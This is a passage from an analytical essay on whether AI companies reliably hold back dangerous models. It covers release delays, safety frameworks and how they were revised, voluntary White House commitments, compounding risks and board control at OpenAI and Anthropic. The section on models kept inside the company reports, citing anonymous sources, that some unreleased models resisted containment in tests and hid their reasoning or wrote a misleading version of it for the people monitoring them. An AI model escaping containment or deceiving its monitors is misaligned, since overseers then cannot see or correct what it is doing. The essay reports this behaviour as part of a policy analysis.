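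At the same time, the company pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. That may set Anthropic back more than the delay itself, because those researchers would otherwise have been helping it stay ahead.

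### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the most dangerous models may never reach the public. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

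Some employees thought the companies should keep their best models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would choose profits over safety.

These accounts are anonymous, and sources who contact a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But both companies' replies were broadly consistent with the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," as the Hugging Face attack had already shown.

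A company can also restrict access to what a model has discovered. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. VandeHei and Allen (2026) explained in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency group to review such findings.

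On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, they had restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Secrecy gives people time to replace weak encryption, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. A rival with a similar model might do so within months.

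The known cases are a poor sample of how companies behave, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies hold back models when they should. Unreleased models leave little public trace, and outsiders still don't know which models OpenAI's safety committee delayed. Nor does any company announce that it released a model despite serious doubts among its staff.

### Releases with little restraint

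In other cases, companies released capable models before they had published much about the risks. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety test results about six weeks later. The companies may have tested these models privately, but without published results, outsiders could not check whether they had tested for dangerous capabilities or what they had found.

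OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, is a more serious case because the company itself had identified a danger, rating the model High for cybersecurity. OpenAI allegedly released it without some safeguards that critics thought this rating required. ARI attributes the dispute partly to ambiguous wording, which can let a company put release ahead of its own safety process. If the critics are right, OpenAI failed to act on a danger it had recognized, which counts directly against premise 3.

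DeepSeek's release of R1's weights in January 2025 is weaker evidence of recklessness, because R1 came out more than a year before Mythos and was far less capable at hacking. The greater concern is what developers of open-weight models will do when their models match Mythos. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the same is true of hacking, a Chinese developer could match Mythos between October 2026 and April 2027. Publishing the weights of such a model would largely defeat the purpose of restricting access to the American ones.

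Careful releases can also look reckless to people who think the whole project is too dangerous. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, because both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him but thought the company was trying its best. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported both statements. A two-month delay, however sincere, won't do much to reassure someone who agrees with Coxon.

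### Why the companies held back

Companies' reasons for holding back models affect how long they are likely to keep doing so. A company that delays a model because it is short of computers will release it when a new data center opens, whether or not the model has become safer. Commentators have suggested four main explanations for past restraint: caution, publicity, scarce computing power and government pressure. More than one could apply to the same decision.

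Caution explains several details well. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company restarted its largest training run only after putting new security requirements in place. But OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

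Publicity is also a plausible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to release is a memorable way to call it powerful. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, when a reputation for safety would have been useful. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has argued that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

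However, a company can seek publicity for a danger that is real, and Epoch AI's review suggests that the danger from Mythos was at least partly real. A desire for publicity also doesn't explain some decisions well. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested brought the company no attention at the time. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, although an earlier announcement might have attracted more buyers.

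The evidence for scarce computing power comes mainly from OpenAI. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, called this a "double-pause" because OpenAI was also considering a safety slowdown. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by delaying a new model. It might even gain by pausing training if it could use the idle computers to serve those customers. But a company trying only to save computing power would be unlikely to choose monitoring that used 20 percent more of it.

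Government pressure influenced some releases. OpenAI staggered GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request and announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives met the president. In December, after The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause cryptography research, they restricted their findings, though they didn't announce a pause. But no law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos in April. Officials have also argued against pausing. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

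Better evidence could help separate these explanations:

| Main reason | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | The company sets a safety test in advance and waits until the model passes, even as a rival releases a stronger one | The company lowers its standard when a rival catches up |
| Publicity | The company announces almost every delay, usually near a product launch or share sale | Internal records show many costly delays that it never announced |
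| Scarce computing power | The delay ends when new computers arrive, with no change in the safeguards | The company had spare capacity and still waited |
| Government pressure | Officials asked for the delay privately, and it ended when they were satisfied | The company made the decision before officials knew about the model |

Most of this evidence is in company records, such as minutes of release meetings, forecasts of lost sales and logs of how the company used its computers. Anthropic's training delay may provide some public evidence. If a rival releases a much stronger model before January and Anthropic still waits until its security work is finished, caution will be the most convincing explanation. If Anthropic starts training early with that work incomplete, it will have let competition override its stated standard.

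## How well voluntary commitments have held

A company that states its safety standard in advance gives outsiders something to check its later decisions against. It may also give itself a reason to meet the standard, because breaking a public promise costs trust. Call that cost B. A company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model, and cares only about profit, will keep its promise when

p × L + B > G,

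where p × L is the loss it expects from a disaster and G is its gain from the release.

In our main example, the company stood to gain $8 billion from the release and expected to lose $5 billion, so it went ahead. A promise would change that decision if breaking it cost more than $3 billion, which is plausible for a company whose business customers care whether it keeps its promises. But if there were only a 1 in 4 chance that anyone would notice the breach, getting caught would have to cost more than $12 billion. And if the company can rewrite its promise beforehand, its only penalty is the loss of trust from rewriting it.

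### How a safety framework works

Most promises about dangerous models are now in safety frameworks. In the AI Seoul Summit (2024) commitments, developers agreed to publish frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. A good framework settles four things in advance:

1. Which capability would make a model too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. This is the capability threshold.
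2. How the company will test whether a model has reached it.
3. What the company will do if it has, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or pausing work.
4. Who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the response is good enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the core of a safety framework as an "if-then" relationship between a measure of danger and a measure of protection. For example, a company might promise that if people without scientific training can complete half the steps of a weapons-planning exercise with the model's help, its safeguards must stop 99 percent of expert attempts to get such help. If the safeguards stop only 95 percent, the company pauses until they improve. The company should base both thresholds on the largest risk it is willing to accept, and should publish that limit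 too.

Real frameworks rarely have such precise numbers. A company might promise "appropriate" safeguards for a model that gives "significant" help, so two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the promise applied.

Even a precise threshold requires judgment. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and the model scores 48 percent, with a margin of error of five points. A cautious company would treat the threshold as crossed, much as OpenAI did with Astra when it couldn't rule out a Critical capability. A company in a hurry could truthfully report that the model scored below the threshold. The company usually runs the test and makes the judgment itself, so outsiders may never learn how close the decision was.

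### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. As GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

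In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold in the company's safety policy for helping people make biological and similar weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards the policy required. This is good evidence that a voluntary framework can affect how a company releases a model. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had weakened those safeguards by dropping the requirement to protect the model's weights from theft by sophisticated insiders.

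On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 replaced it with more limited commitments, including a promise to delay a highly capable model when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and put more emphasis on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. It said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Its main argument was that pausing alone could make the world "less safe" by letting the least careful developers set the pace.

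The models of racing support only part of this argument. Gan's estimates suggest that a lone pause would be a poor substitute for a common rule but would still reduce the chance of catastrophe. A lone pause can make the world less safe only if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, so that valuable safety work or influence is lost when it falls behind. Anthropic believes this about itself, but any other developer could believe the same, and then none of them would pause.

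Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much, and asked why any other company would make this promise if Anthropic couldn't.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defended the company. It notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast," as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

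The warning about rivals appears in the earlier policies, but its scope widened. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024 the policy allowed loosening if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. A reader who relied on the 2023 version could not have expected ordinary commercial competition to end the promise.

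A company that reserved the right to revise a promise hasn't lied when it does so, but the change may still be unfair to people who relied on the promise. Mowshowitz wrote in a second post that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when they made important decisions. An engineer who took a job there because of its promise to pause can't easily get those years back.

Still, a company can show restraint without a promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, but it restricted Mythos less than two months later and delayed the training of its next models in November. Dropping the commitment mainly made it harder for outsiders to know beforehand what the company would do.

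The new policy has also changed often. By July 8, it had reached version 3.4, the fourth revision in less than five months, which still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Frequent revision isn't necessarily bad, since models change quickly and a revision can make a policy stricter. Version 3.2, for instance, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 showing the changes.

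### When a rival releases first

Other developers have similar escape clauses. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its required safeguards if another developer released a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that reducing its own safeguards won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

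Google DeepMind's clause was shorter and less demanding. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, Meta's model may never cross them.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Once criminals can download a model that writes attacks on hospitals, a second company that withholds a similar model protects few patients and also keeps it from the hospitals' own security teams. OpenAI's clause is considerably better than a simple right to match competitors because its conditions would require the company to admit publicly what it was doing.

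Small additions to a risk can accumulate. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the risk of a disaster by 5 percent. Each can say that it barely changed the risk, but together they have raised it by about 63 percent. A company can also weaken its safeguards while staying safer than a rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 70 percent and still be the more careful company. A third developer could then use OpenAI's new level to justify its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

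These clauses also limit how much the frameworks can support premise 4 of the self-interest argument, that every capable developer will hold back. A promise that ends when a rival stops holding back gives the least protection when competitive pressure is greatest.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on topics such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

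The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, they asked whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior, and whether it had a program for detecting threats from its own staff. They gave a company a point for each question if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks and news reports.

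The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple came last with 13 percent, or 4 points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

The companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights from theft. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is worrying because anyone who steals the weights can bypass every other safeguard. However, some of those 11 companies develop few models of their own, so the commitment barely applies to them. A company that does protect its weights also has good reason not to describe how.

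A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and nobody had created a way to monitor the commitments. Apple also had just five months between signing and the cutoff. The average of 53 percent therefore probably underestimates how many promises the companies kept. It is a better measure of how many the public could check, and it implies that nearly half were unverifiable.

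A high score also doesn't prove that the promises changed a company's behavior. OpenAI was already testing its models before release in 2023, and it might have earned many of its points without signing the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment within about six months, partly to show whether their behavior had changed.

The commitments also had little to do with the decision to release a model. The companies promised to release model weights "only when intended," but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the companies gave no details on how they would decide. A company could have scored 100 percent and still published the weights of a dangerous model. The July 2023 signers also limited their promises to models more powerful than any available at the time, so the promises did not cover a new model that only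 matched the leading one.

### What the frameworks promise

While Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done, Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI examined what companies said they would do. In December 2025 they scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted some criteria more heavily, and published a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

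Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Two months after receiving its score, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the highest-scoring framework of 2025 no longer exists in that form.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median framework's score.

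| Area | Median score | Score with every best current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Decision-making and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for oversight, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Airlines and banks already know how to give someone outside the sales department the authority to object. Yet seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The table's last column is lowest for measuring risks, which is partly a scientific problem. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

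Most companies also used vague phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. A company that promises to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing.

Low scores don't show that companies behave dangerously. A developer might do excellent safety work it never wrote down, or write down plans it doesn't follow. AI companies are also much younger than the industries the criteria came from, and some flexibility is sensible when nobody knows which tests will still work next year. But a framework that leaves the important decisions open does little to bind the company that wrote it. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold those companies to account.

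### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

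The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems;
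- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

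The internal checks address a weakness in how companies handle warnings from their own staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball summarized company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor with direct access to the board might have taken the employees' concerns to people who weren't responsible for the schedule.

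Outside audits and board oversight are also improvements on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring system. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board committee, so the public may still not learn whether a company kept its word. The four layers also don't require a company to hold a model back until it has fixed the problems the auditor found. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). For example, a company could hire a demanding auditor but let it examine only one product.

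The accord may not have changed much inside the companies. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had previously promised to. Gan pointed out that the accord also sets no limit on the speed of development.

Some commentators discuss a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which appears to be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence under another name. Duball uses the first title for a four-point plan that the same six companies signed after the same meeting with Trump, with the same outside evaluation and board committee. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, use the second title. Counting them as two agreements would therefore overstate how much the companies have promised.

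The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the commitment as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step," but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The favorable view has some merit because voluntary measures, as Wang and colleagues observe, let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than minimizing their legal risk. If five developers organize their audits in five ways, they may discover which works best, whereas a legislature that acted first might require everyone to use a worse one.

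The most important open questions about release decisions are practical: who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens when a company rejects the auditor's advice. The accord's supporters could answer these without a law. For example, the companies could agree to publish a summary of each audit and to announce any release that went against the auditor's recommendation. Breaches would then be easy to notice, which would give the companies more reason to keep their promise.

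### What a promise achieves without a law

Even a promise that a company can withdraw gives people a public standard to judge it by. Critics could object to Anthropic's February revision because they could compare it with the old text. If the company had never promised to pause, its freedom to continue would have attracted little attention. Employees who oppose a release can also appeal to a written standard, which is easier than relying only on their own judgment that a model is too dangerous.

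One company's standards can put pressure on others. When one developer commits to outside audits, its rivals find it harder to argue that such audits are impossible. Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work this way, but the SaferAI scores suggest that it has only partly succeeded. Every practice behind the 54 percent figure was already in use at some company, but the typical company had adopted about a third of what its peers had shown to be possible.

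Promises can also help people who sue AI companies. Someone trying to prove negligence could show a jury that the company called a safeguard necessary in its own framework, then released the model without it. A company that advertises a promise it doesn't keep may also face claims that it deceived its customers. This makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, so its lawyers have good reason to replace "will" with "may consider." OpenAI and its critics read the same framework differently in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which shows how hard a vague promise would be to use in court.

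Voluntary commitments can serve as drafts for legislation. Lawmakers can start from procedures that frontier AI companies have already tried, and the companies can't easily call their own procedures unworkable. GovAI credits the early frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which turned parts of those frameworks into legal duties.

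Voluntary commitments are useful as a draft of regulation only if lawmakers go on to enact it. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the 2026 accord likewise acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time." But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to support calls for guardrails on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating such promises as a permanent solution could lead to a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability. Promises can even delay a law if they persuade legislators that the companies already have the problem under control.

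## When leaders, owners or developers change

A company that keeps its promises today may have different people in charge by the time it finishes a more dangerous model. This weakens premise 4 of the self-interest argument even if every current leader is careful, because the premise requires restraint to continue. Just Security says that Anthropic's choices about Mythos appear reasonable but the next company's might not be. Anthropic's next chief executive might also choose less reasonably, as might the current one after five more years of competition.

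Restraint that depends on particular people can end in four ways:

- A new chief executive takes over and is more willing to release dangerous models.
- New owners gain control, or a stock-market listing gives investors more influence.
- The same leader stays but has a change of mind, perhaps because a rival is catching up.
- A new developer reaches the same capability and makes its own decision.

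A company can structure its board and shares to guard against a careless successor, an unsuitable buyer or a change of mind by its own leader, but this gives it no control over a new competitor.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each company has a 3 percent chance a year of coming under a leader who would release a dangerous model. (Nobody has measured the real rate.) The chance that one company avoids such a leader for ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent, which leaves a 26 percent chance that it doesn't. For n companies over t years, the chance that at least one comes under such a leader is

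1 − 0.97^(n × t),

as long as the changes are independent. With five companies and ten years, that is 78 percent. To keep it below 5 percent, each company's yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent, or one such change in a thousand years.

Such a change is much less likely to disrupt a short restriction on one model. At the same 3 percent rate, the chance of one at any of five companies during the roughly two months that Anthropic restricted Mythos would be 2.5 percent. The possibility of new leaders is therefore little reason to distrust a particular delay, though it is a strong reason not to rely on voluntary restraint for decades.

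Some events, such as a recession or government demands for faster releases, could change several companies at once. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an event that puts all five companies under such leaders, and a separate 2 percent chance for each company alone. Each company's total risk is still about 3 percent a year, but the chance that at least one changes within ten years is 67 percent, compared with 78 percent if the companies changed independently. If they always changed together, it would be 26 percent, the same as for a single company.

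Correlation also makes the worst case more likely. The chance that all five companies come under such leaders during the decade rises from about 0.1 percent when the changes are independent to nearly 10 percent with the shared event. If that happened, there might be no careful company left to warn the public or give defenders early access to a model.

A careless new leader at one company could also lower standards at others whose leaders haven't changed. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets it reduce its safeguards under certain conditions after a rival releases a comparable model without them.

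### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning leader could release a dangerous model. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of people who all want to do good and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates whether the action would help, but the estimates contain errors. The action happens even if only one person decides in favor, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member, who has probably overestimated the benefits.

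Suppose releasing a model would do $10 billion more harm than good. Each company estimates the net benefit with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 billion, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. A single company would release it 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one company releases it is 58 percent with five companies and 82 percent with ten. A larger group has more chances for one company to make a bad mistake, even though the companies are no more reckless.

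In the racing models, the most reckless player matters because its rivals have a reason to take similar risks. The unilateralist's curse would apply even to ten charities that weren't competing with each other.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg thought that people in this position should give more weight to the group's judgment. They could discuss their evidence, vote, or act alone only when the case for acting looks unusually good. If three of the five companies had to agree, the chance of the harmful release would fall to about 3 percent. If instead each company released the model only when it estimated a net benefit of more than about $8 billion, the chance that any of the five would release it would fall back to 16 percent. But a company that trusts its own judgment too much is unlikely to adopt such a rule voluntarily.

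Giving every company a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one would decide. If the release would really do $10 billion more good than harm, all five companies would approve it only 42 percent of the time. The example also assumes that the companies' errors are independent. If they use the same safety tests, they may all miss the same danger, and adding more companies would then make less difference.

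### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders tried to prevent any leader or investor from putting profit first. They set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they didn't want a commercial company such as Google to build extremely powerful AI. By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary with several protections described in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and any profits above a cap would go to the nonprofit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept the company focused on its mission.

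Six months later, on November 17, 2023, the board used its power and fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

The board could legally dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make the dismissal last. A board has little left to govern if the company's staff leave and its investors stop funding it. The crisis is weaker evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the firing. If the directors had shown employees alarming test results, more of them might have sided with the board.

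Directors also depend on what the chief executive tells them. In a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). A jury decided the case against Musk in May 2026.

Two of OpenAI's most prominent safety researchers, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they would accept later releases if a model took longer to meet their safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reported both statements.

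The departures show how a company can become less cautious without replacing its chief executive. When the most worried employees leave, those who remain are less worried on average, and the next objection to a release may have fewer supporters.

### When the same leader changes course

In 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." In 2024 OpenAI proposed moving control from the nonprofit to a for-profit company whose directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests.

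Money was part of the reason. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment. This made Altman's earlier position expensive to keep, whether or not his character had changed.

Leaders can also change their minds for good reasons. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls OpenAI's old fear of releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" and says the company should start cautiously and relax its limits as it learns more. A leader who never relaxed them would still be withholding GPT-2, which is harmless by today's standards. OpenAI released the full model only after watching for misuse, so it had evidence about the risks. An investor's deadline or a rival's progress provides no such evidence. Altman promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, which would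 help outsiders judge whether a change followed evidence or pressure, but they would still be relying on his explanation.

More than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, opposed the restructuring plan in *Not for Private Gain*, a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that the nonprofit's directors had a duty to the public that the attorneys general could enforce. Under the proposed structure, shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting profit, but nobody could sue them on the public's behalf for neglecting safety. OpenAI replied that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit and help the public benefit from AI.

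The nonprofit kept control in the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Nonprofit control therefore survived an attempt by OpenAI's own leaders to end it. But the company needed approval from California and Delaware, whose officials probably could not have demanded much from an ordinary private company. The episode is better evidence for legal oversight than for self-regulation.

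The foundation is still not fully independent. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also sit on the company's board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 the foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

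### What a public benefit corporation can refuse

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk, they would have had a duty to accept his offer because it was far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

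Similarly, this legal form lets careful directors turn down a profitable release, but it does much less to restrain careless ones, because a company can describe almost any release as good for humanity. For instance, a model that finds software flaws helps hospitals defend themselves, and the directors can decide that this outweighs the help it gives attackers.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. The few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, provide little precedent because they are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI and don't sell anything that could help someone make a biological weapon.

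### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic added its Long-Term Benefit Trust because being a public benefit corporation leaves so much to its directors' discretion. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees could elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. They can now elect four of seven. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 also gave its founders special voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains this in detail.

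| Group | Voting power |
|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of three directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| Public stockholders | Share the remaining 49.9 percent on most matters |
| Employees | Vote on certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Hold a class of shares with no votes, except where the law requires them |

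This structure gives strong protection against new owners. Someone could buy every share on the stock market and still have only 49.9 percent of the votes. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major steps, such as the sale of a majority of the shares or the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

It gives less protection if the people already in charge change their minds. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for them to defer to the board. The trustees could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that might take weeks, and a company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

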